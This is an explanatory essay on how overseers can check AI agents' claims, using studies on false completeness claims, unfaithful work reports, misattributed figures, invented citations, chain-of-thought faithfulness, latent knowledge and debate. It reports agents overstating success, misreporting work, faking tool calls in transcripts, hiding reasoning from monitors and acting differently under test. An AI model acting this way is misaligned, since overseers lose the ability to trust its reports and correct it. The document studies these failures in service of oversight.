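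Agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects. Some had seen only part of a file, and others read a defect but didn't report it. When the researchers asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. Similarly, an AI that read about a hairline crack in the bracket's file might describe what such files normally say instead of the crack.

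### What a claim of completeness is worth

An overseer sees the claim and has to work back to the review. The study did not count how many of the 366 complete runs said that they were complete, so assume in the agents' favour that all of them did. There would then be 366 true claims of completeness and 409 false ones:

366 / (366 + 409) ≈ 47%

At most 47% of the claims were true. Before hearing a claim, an overseer who knew the overall figures would have put the chance of a complete review at 32%. The claim raises that chance to 47% at most, because agents with incomplete reviews made the same claim 53% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.53, or about 1.9.

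That calculation counts a review as complete if the agent saw one line of each file. In about 220 runs (19.3%), the agent saw every line that the researchers could trace to a particular file. If a complete review means reading everything, at most 220 / (220 + 409), or 35%, of the claims were true.

The same ceiling, calculated from touched files, is 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55% for GPT-5.6-sol and 69% for Grok-4.6. Grok's figure looks best because it made only 8 false claims in 100 runs, but it did not mention untouched files in another 54. An overseer who penalises only false statements would favour such a model, and could avoid this by requiring every report to list the files the agent did not open.

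Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 further trials with six of the models, requiring the agent to use helper agents in half of them and forbidding it in the other half. With helpers, the number of complete reviews rose from 258 to 405 out of 600, and false claims of completeness fell from 207 to 98. By the same calculation, at most 81% of claims of completeness could be true with helpers, compared with 55% without. Most of that gain came from agents completing more reviews, since the maximum likelihood ratio rose only from about 1.7 to 2.0. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading increased from 81% to 94%.

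These percentages do not apply to AI agents in general. The researchers chose large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

Training may explain this behaviour, if graders who see only the final message prefer a claim of a complete review to an admission that the review was incomplete. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported reducing these claims by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The OverclaimBench tasks are long but possible, so training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them.

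### When the work is real and the claim goes too far

OverclaimBench uses tasks that researchers designed, so it can't show how often agents misreport in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used logged conversations between software developers and AI coding agents to check 435 work reports against what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained two or more.

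The developers had all chosen to log their work on public projects, so they may not be typical. Yang and colleagues could not resolve some claims from the logs, and did not count these against the agent. They present 37.24% as a figure for their sample, not as an estimate for all coding agents.

To find out what goes wrong, they examined a separate set of 339 claims on which agents had conceded after users challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

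| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent said "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent stated a possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the old one |

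The shares may overstate how common easily noticed mistakes are. Faulty explanations are also closer to factual errors about software than to misreports of work. Still, the largest category is useful to study because its agents had often done real work. The agent that said "Done" had run 225 tests, all of which passed. Another agent tested a plug-in's startup using a stand-in for the real program, and the test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but the plug-in hung on the next attempt.

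In both cases, the agent accurately described real evidence that did not support the conclusion. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents state what a test covered and what remains unchecked. For the bracket, the agent might report "passed at half the required load; not tested at full load".

They also built a detector. It gives an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, the work report and the log of everything before it, with checks based on the four categories. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones, so a faithful claim was about 7.5 times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and the ratio fell to about 2.4. Telling the checker what to look for therefore helps an overseer considerably. The researchers caution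 that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false figures in papers by AI research agents are fabricated, as people often describe them. In the benchmark it used, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and an AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers on integrity. The judge mostly found that papers described something slightly different from the work done, such as 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. It rarely found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

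The researchers then sampled numerical results from 18 papers and looked for each one in the agent's files. They traced 158 to the right source but not the other 53. Of those, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 were not in the files at all. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real numbers from the wrong place. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported that its method increased the size of a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds. The six missing numbers may not have been invented either, since an agent can compute a value without saving it.

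This undermines the obvious check of searching the agent's files for the number. That search found essentially every properly sourced result, but it also accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones, so its likelihood ratio was only about 1.05 to 1.15. If an AI reports that the bracket held 412 kilonewtons, the inspector needs to know that this was the bracket's load, measured in this test, and finding "412" somewhere in the test data adds almost no evidence of that.

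Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. It repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and people could trace more than half of the rest. An overseer can give weight to a pass from such a checker, but should treat a missing pass as a reason to look further, not as proof of an error.

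### Citations that work and sources that do not open

When an AI cites a public web page, a reader can check the citation without any log. In the most complete audit of 2026, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write cited answers to research questions. Their software fetched each cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

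Two scoring rules probably make those last figures too low. When uncertain, the judge counted a claim as unsupported, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. These rules can't easily explain why the share of supported claims fell when the researchers let two models search more. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links kept working, so a long list of working links is poor evidence of careful reading.

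The audit counts every page that does not open as a failed link, whether the page is behind a paywall, has disappeared or never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate these cases by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a link as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten models, mostly from 2025, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% were probably invented. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the links classed as invented may have pointed to real pages.

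| State of the cited source | Onweller and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a paywall | Failed link | Usually left undecided | Buy access |
| Deleted | Failed link | Classed as dead but real, if archived | Read the archived copy |
| Never existed | Failed link | Classed as invented | Reject the citation |
| Confidential | Not covered | Not covered | Ask someone who has access |

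The paywall row covers many academic sources. In one of Rao and colleagues' tests, between 7% and 17% of links returned a refusal, mostly from scholarly publishers, and the researchers did not count these links as dead. Confidential sources are even harder to check. No public archive can show that a company's internal file ever existed, so the inspector can't tell an invented file name from a genuine one.

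Invented links are easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, fewer than 1% of the final links were confirmed dead. But the tool checks only whether a page exists. Once every model uses one, a working link will be even weaker evidence that the page supports the claim.

How often models invent references also depends on the request. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on heart medicine, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all after the eleventh entry. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence invented citations.

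A model can also use a source without citing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected chat logs from 613 users, including the search results the models received. Some claims in the answers matched pages that the model had retrieved but not cited, so a reader who checked every citation would not learn about those pages.

### Where an idea came from

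A dispute in autumn 2026 shows that an idea is much harder to trace than a number. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced in September that its biology lab had used AI agents to discover an unusual pattern in viral DNA. The discovery resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported doubts about Anthropic's claim that its AI had made the discovery independently. A University of Copenhagen researcher said his team had shared research with Anthropic's model Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched it.

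The match is weak evidence that the agents drew on the Copenhagen team's work, because two groups that search the same kind of data for similar patterns may well find the same thing independently. To learn more, an outsider would need to know what data Anthropic used in training, who could open the Copenhagen team's conversations, and what instructions staff gave the agents. Anthropic holds all of that evidence, so outsiders would have to trust its answers.

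Even a full log of the agents' work might not settle who had the idea. It would show what data they searched, but if a model picked up the idea in training, the idea is in its weights and the log wouldn't show where it came from. The biological claim is much easier to check, since other scientists can look for the same pattern in the DNA. An overseer can often test whether a finding is true without knowing who had the idea. A patent office or a prize committee also has to decide who deserves credit, so it needs to know whose idea it was.

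### What the transcript made measurable

Smyth and colleagues could count untouched files only because they had kept the transcript, the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. With the final briefs alone, they could not have told the 409 false claims of completeness from true ones. Yang and colleagues needed the transcript to learn that the health check had covered an older version. Alfaqeeh and colleagues relied on the agents' complete working files. With only the finished papers, they could not have told whether a number came from the wrong experiment or from no experiment at all.

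Transcripts also have gaps. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 challenged claims they started with, because the logs did not record the software's state.

An inspector who cannot get the transcript can still gather evidence about whether the AI read the files by having defects planted in them. In OverclaimBench, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Reporting the defect therefore multiplies the odds that the agent read those lines by about 46, and missing it divides the odds by about 6. The bracket maker, or someone else with access to the archive, would have to plant the defects without telling the AI. A handful of planted defects could not show that the AI had read all 240 files, because each defect tests only the file that contains it.

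A transcript is a useful record only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with the transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An overseer who relies on a transcript therefore needs to either know what software wrote it and whether the agent could also write to it, or have receipts, which are signed records of each tool call and its result.

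## Reports of reasoning inside the model

A complete transcript would show the inspector which of the 240 files the AI opened and what the test rig returned, but not how the AI concluded "safe" from this evidence, because that reasoning took place inside the model. The AI can describe its reasoning, though, and most current systems will do so at length.

### What the overseer gets to read

Often the overseer sees text that the model wrote before answering, which researchers call its chain of thought. A language model writes a little at a time, and whatever it has written becomes input for what it writes next. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets this out in two steps. Given a question x, the model M generates a chain of thought c, and then generates an answer y from the question and the chain of thought together:

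c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

The chain of thought can influence the answer because it is part of the model's input. But the input also includes the question, and the model may answer from the question alone.

Some companies show only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out an important sentence. An overseer can also ask the AI to explain its answer afterward. The model then generates the explanation from the question and the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer.

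Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible if it would convince a reader. Suppose the AI calls the bracket safe mainly because the request came on a respected manufacturer's letterhead, and then writes a competent page about load paths. The page is plausible but unfaithful. It might also be correct, and an inspector who can check every line doesn't need to know how the AI reached its answer. Faithfulness matters when the inspector can't check the lines and hopes the text will at least reveal whether the AI relied on something it shouldn't have.

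### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by interfering with it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them. If a researcher inserts a wrong load figure and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on that figure.

In a more common test, experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a senior engineer favours option C. Among the cases where the model switches to C, they count how often its chain of thought mentions the hint. Apart from random variation between runs, only the hint can explain the switch, so the experimenters know something about the true cause and can check whether the model discloses it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a second AI model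 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint, because keyword searches can mislead.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known version of this experiment, which used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both were leading reasoning models in early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

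A chain of thought that mentions no improper influence is only weak evidence that there was none. If the AI was not improperly influenced, its chain of thought would nearly always mention no such influence. If it was, and it behaved like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its chain of thought would still omit the influence 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, which would raise the probability that the AI reasoned properly from 50% to 57%. For DeepSeek R1, the ratio is about 1.6 and the probability 62%.

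Faithfulness also varies widely. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the experiment used only one set of exam questions and only hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with users. Other research the paper reviews found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use, without planted hints.

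*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this measure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. The objection is fair, although the paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It matters to someone asking whether the model misrepresents itself, but less to the inspector, who needs to know about the letterhead either way. Researchers therefore use a separate term, monitorability, for how well the text lets an overseer detect what they care about. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

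A stronger defence of chains of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. A model adding up loads across forty load cases, for example, has to write the intermediate totals in its chain of thought. Hint tests don't cover such tasks, because a model can take a hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a harmful task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models could hide what they were doing only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people or repeated practice against the monitor.

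The inspector can test whether the AI needs its chain of thought by having it judge brackets whose condition is already known, without writing anything first. If its accuracy collapses, it was relying on the chain of thought. If its accuracy hardly changes, it can reach its verdicts without the text, and the inspector has little reason to treat the text as their cause. Stronger models can do more without writing, so the result for one model may not hold for a stronger one.

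### The guarded diamond

Hint tests work because the experimenter already knows what influenced the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how an overseer could get the truth from an AI that understands things no person does.

In one thought experiment, an AI runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage. They would give a high rating to a plan that let a thief take the diamond and left a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without representing the picture and the theft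 somewhere in its internal state, and this information is its latent knowledge.

The obvious solution is to ask. Developers could add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the vault. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it stayed accurate on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and answers with that. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would reply as follows:

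| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can't reliably label thefts that fool them, so the training set contains only cases they understand. The two reporters give identical answers on those cases, so their scores don't distinguish the honest one. Human error gives the human simulator a higher score. If people mislabel 2 cases in every 100, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 100, while the direct translator scores 98.

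The inspector wants a direct translator. A human simulator would only return the verdict the inspector would have reached from the evidence a person can understand. Even without any intent to deceive, it would return "safe" as often for a defect that leaves no sign a person would recognise as for a sound bracket, so that verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

This affects how an overseer should build a track record. Both kinds of reporter will do well in a trial where experienced inspectors supply the answers by reading the files. If engineers instead load each bracket until it breaks, a human simulator will give wrong answers about the brackets that fool inspectors. Christiano and colleagues agree that labels based on what happened would favour the direct translator, but they doubt that this is enough in the worst case, because training might instead produce a reporter that simulates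 a better-informed person.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker looks for any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter.

The builder might start by improving the data. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it to fool other people, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. If an observer checks only a few of them and misses the one the operator exploited, a reporter that simulates this observer will get the case wrong. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100. That reporter would pass every test a human operator could devise and still miss an attack that used physics no human knows.

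The builder could then have AI assistants teach people the physics. The breaker answers that training a model to predict something may take far less computing power than finding an explanation people can follow. A future model might predict how proteins fold with much less computing power than any system would need to explain why. People could also try to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

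Other proposals change what training rewards, so that it prefers the direct translator even when both reporters answer the training questions equally well.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person requires a whole model of how people think | If the predictor is complicated enough, translating it is harder still |
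| Penalise computing time | The translator can reuse work the predictor has done | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
| Penalise use of the predictor's final results | The translator needs facts about the diamond, not the finished footage | What people will believe may be settled before what will happen |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | A simulator reports a theft only where people would notice it | A reporter may learn to keep false answers consistent |
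| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can pass information in code, through answers that people can't check |
| Train reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each small update may preserve honesty | A stronger predictor may start to represent the world in a wholly new way |

In the counterexample about timing, a careful thief rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a dishonest reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and answer "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft goes ahead. An honest reporter needs that result, so a penalty on using late results can favour the dishonest one.

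The table's last two proposals come from a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the original report. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The prizes went to proposals that overcame every counterexample listed so far. The Center then described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals. Several entrants suggested training many reporters and trusting those that agree. The Center replied that this helps only if some of the reporters are direct translators to begin with. Panels of AI judges have the same weakness when the judges share mistakes.

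These counterexamples prove only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, and they called their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%. The thought experiment's lesson for overseers is that good answers to questions people can check do not by themselves show that a model will report what it knows about questions they can't check.

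### Asking a model about its own state

Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by putting a known state into a model and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

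With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, so a positive report was good evidence of an injected state, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 7 or more. A denial was nearly worthless as evidence that no state had been injected, with a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The injected states were artificial, so these figures don't show how well a model could report what made it call a bracket safe.

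Outsiders can test a model's reports of confidence without access to its internals by counting how often it is right when it claims to be 90% sure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and state its confidence each time. After they adjusted the stated figures against known answers, the figures predicted accuracy better than a measure based on how consistent the 20 answers were. On three tests of spotting deception, however, no confidence measure did better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's stated confidence may therefore be reliable for trivia but not for detecting deception, so overseers need to test it separately on the kind of task they are overseeing.

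### Looking inside instead

Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model directly, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The answer was correct, but the explanation, though plausible, didn't describe what the model had done.

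An instrument like this could in principle read the predictor's knowledge of the diamond without any help from the reporter. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise some fact from a model's internal activity. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) cite a medical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal activity and how well its output reflected them. Konrad and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. An overseer who only has to decide whether to believe the model could be more hopeful, because the model's internal activity contained warnings that its answers left out.

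Probes have their own version of the diamond problem, though, because they learn from labeled cases. If the labels record what people believed, a probe may learn to detect what people would believe, and it will then miss the same defects as a human simulator. Probes are most trustworthy where physical tests can supply the labels, but there the inspector could often use such tests to check the AI's verdicts directly.

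Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't require such inspection before allowing an AI system into use. They call the demand to understand a model first "the open-box fallacy". One of their reasons is that ability varies sharply between similar tasks, so a general account of a model doesn't show whether it is fit for a particular job. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex management problem those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. They also point out that hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence to oversee surgeons, without anyone asking for a theory of the surgeon's brain.

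They would license a particular use of an AI system on the same basis, which they call calibrated verification. It has six requirements: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each requirement scores 1 if it is in place and 0 if it is not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

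score = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A system that scores zero on any criterion doesn't get permission, so excellent monitoring can't make up for a lack of independent checks. This rule is hard to meet when evidence is hidden. If only the AI can check its verdicts on brackets, the system scores zero on independent checks, however well its developers understand its internal workings. Konrad and colleagues would still let it advise a named person who takes responsibility for the decision.

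The comparison with surgeons is weaker if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitoring might catch such a change in behaviour, but it is often missing even in medicine. A review they cite found plans for a prospective study after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 approved AI devices. They accept that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and they count it as one source of evidence among several.

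Their case is strongest for claims that a test outside the model can settle. For example, engineers can test brackets by breaking a sample, whatever is going on inside the AI. When no test can settle a claim, internal evidence may be the best the overseer can get. But without a test, it is also hard to know whether a probe is detecting the model's knowledge or a reflection of human opinion.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

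An explanation that reveals little about the model can still change the reader's mind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind that measured this. Online participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate, with or without an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the 71.3% achieved by the majority verdict of several unaided people.

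The researchers then varied what people saw when they judged these uncertain sentences. Without help, individual participants were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. Seeing the AI's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the gain on misjudged sentences could be due to chance. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right about 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than people without help on those it had misjudged. They over-relied on the display even though it included warnings in several places that its contents could mislead.

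The AI's reasoning and verdicts moved people towards its answer whether or not it was correct, while the quotations mostly did so when it was correct. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy on the whole set by giving the uncertain sentences to people who saw only search results and quotations, and leaving the rest to the AI, compared with 89.3% when those people had no assistance.

In a later round, with participants drawn from the same pool, practice had raised unaided accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer measurably affected accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered overall accuracy. An assistant that helps new inspectors could therefore make experienced inspectors less accurate.

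Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem across a wider range of tasks. They chose questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, where the overseer most needed help, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The explanations did no measurable harm on those questions, but they gave no clear help either. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. Participants in both studies were members of the public, and specialists might be harder to mislead.

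Training may make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. Konrad and colleagues cite Wen and others, who found that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

The display that worked best for Jain and colleagues included quotations, but the inspector can't see quotations from the maker's files. The closest condition they tested showed a verdict and a confidence score without quotations, and this also caused over-reliance. Showing only a verdict did no statistically clear harm. The inspector could therefore ask for the AI's verdict first and read its explanation only after writing down their own estimate. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research which found that committing to a decision before seeing an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Someone with access to the files could also check the passages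 the AI relies on.

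## Arguments from evidence that only the AI systems can see

Checking the passages an AI relies on does not show what it left out. Suppose a manufacturer has load-tested ten brackets of the same design, and an AI supplied by the manufacturer quotes three passing results to an inspector. The quotations are accurate, but how useful they are to the inspector depends on how the AI chose them.

Suppose a bracket passes a test 90% of the time if the design is safe and 50% if it is not. If the inspector drew three of the ten results at random and all three were passes, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9³ / 0.5³, or about 5.8. An AI that selects results to get approval will show three passes whenever there are at least three among the ten. There almost always are if the design is safe, but there are also 94.5% of the time if it is unsafe, so the ratio is only about 1.06. If the inspector starts out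 80% confident that the design is safe, the same three passes raise that to 96% if they were drawn at random, but only to 81% if the AI selected them.

### When to treat silence as bad news

In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found conditions under which selectively showing evidence stops working. Suppose an independent laboratory has scored every bracket design for durability from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. The maker's AI wants the inspector to believe its design's score is as high as possible. It can show the laboratory's certificate, which the inspector can check, or say nothing, but it cannot alter the certificate.

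1. If every AI said nothing, the inspector would assume the average score, 3. An AI with a 4 or a 5 does better by showing it.
2. Silence then comes only from designs that scored 1, 2 or 3, so the inspector assumes 2. An AI with a 3 now shows it.
3. Silence comes only from designs that scored 1 or 2, so the inspector assumes 1.5, and an AI with a 2 shows it.
4. Only designs that scored 1 remain, so the inspector treats silence as a 1.

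Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, because the inspector's suspicion makes hiding a score pointless. It does require that the inspector can check whatever the AI shows, that the AI is free to show it, and that the inspector knows a score exists. Confidential files break the second condition. If the maker isn't allowed to release any test results, the inspector can't treat silence as a sign of a bad score.

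The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the listener isn't sure that the speaker has any evidence. Suppose the laboratory has tested only 50 of 100 designs, ten at each score, and an AI cannot prove that its design is untested. The untested designs would average 3. An AI with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among them, and the inspector's best estimate for a silent AI becomes

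(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.6

An AI with a score of 3 or more still gains by showing it. The inspector's estimate is right on average for the 70 silent designs, but far too generous for the 20 whose AIs are hiding low scores. If the laboratory had tested 90 of the 100 designs, only AIs with a score of 1 would gain by hiding it, and the inspector's estimate for a silent design would fall to 1.7. A complete list of the tests an AI has run, even without their results, may therefore help the inspector more than another favourable result.

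Many people also fail to draw the right conclusion when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would respond. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld. An article on VoxEU, an economic policy research site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". An overseer who cannot access the AI's evidence will rarely get the feedback that makes people more skeptical, because nobody tells them afterwards what the AI withheld.

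### A second AI that has seen the same evidence

If the inspector can't find out what the maker's AI left out, another AI might. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to point out what the other has omitted or misdescribed. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

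In the example of the ten load tests, a second AI whose goal is to get the inspector to reject the design would look for failures. The tests produce at least three failures 94.5% of the time if the design is unsafe, compared with 7% if it is safe.

| What the inspector sees | Chance if the design is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three results drawn at random, all passes | 73% | 12.5% | 5.8 |
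| Three passes chosen by an AI that wants approval | Nearly 100% | 94.5% | 1.06 |
| Three passes chosen by that AI, and an opposing AI that cannot find three failures | 93% | 5.5% | 17 |

The opponent's failure to find bad results is far more informative than the three good results. The inspector doesn't need to know how many tests exist, which deals with Dye's problem. But the figure of 17 assumes that the opponent saw all ten results, tried to win, and could not have invented three failures without the inspector noticing.

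### Experiments with a hidden story

Early tests of debate hid evidence from the judge. They used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and the judge had to choose between two answers without reading the text. In two 2022 papers, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates and recruited better debaters. Most of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and defended opposite answers to a question about it. They could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they came from the story. After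 every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer. Continuing incurred a small penalty, which gave the judge a reason to stop once another round was unlikely to help.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

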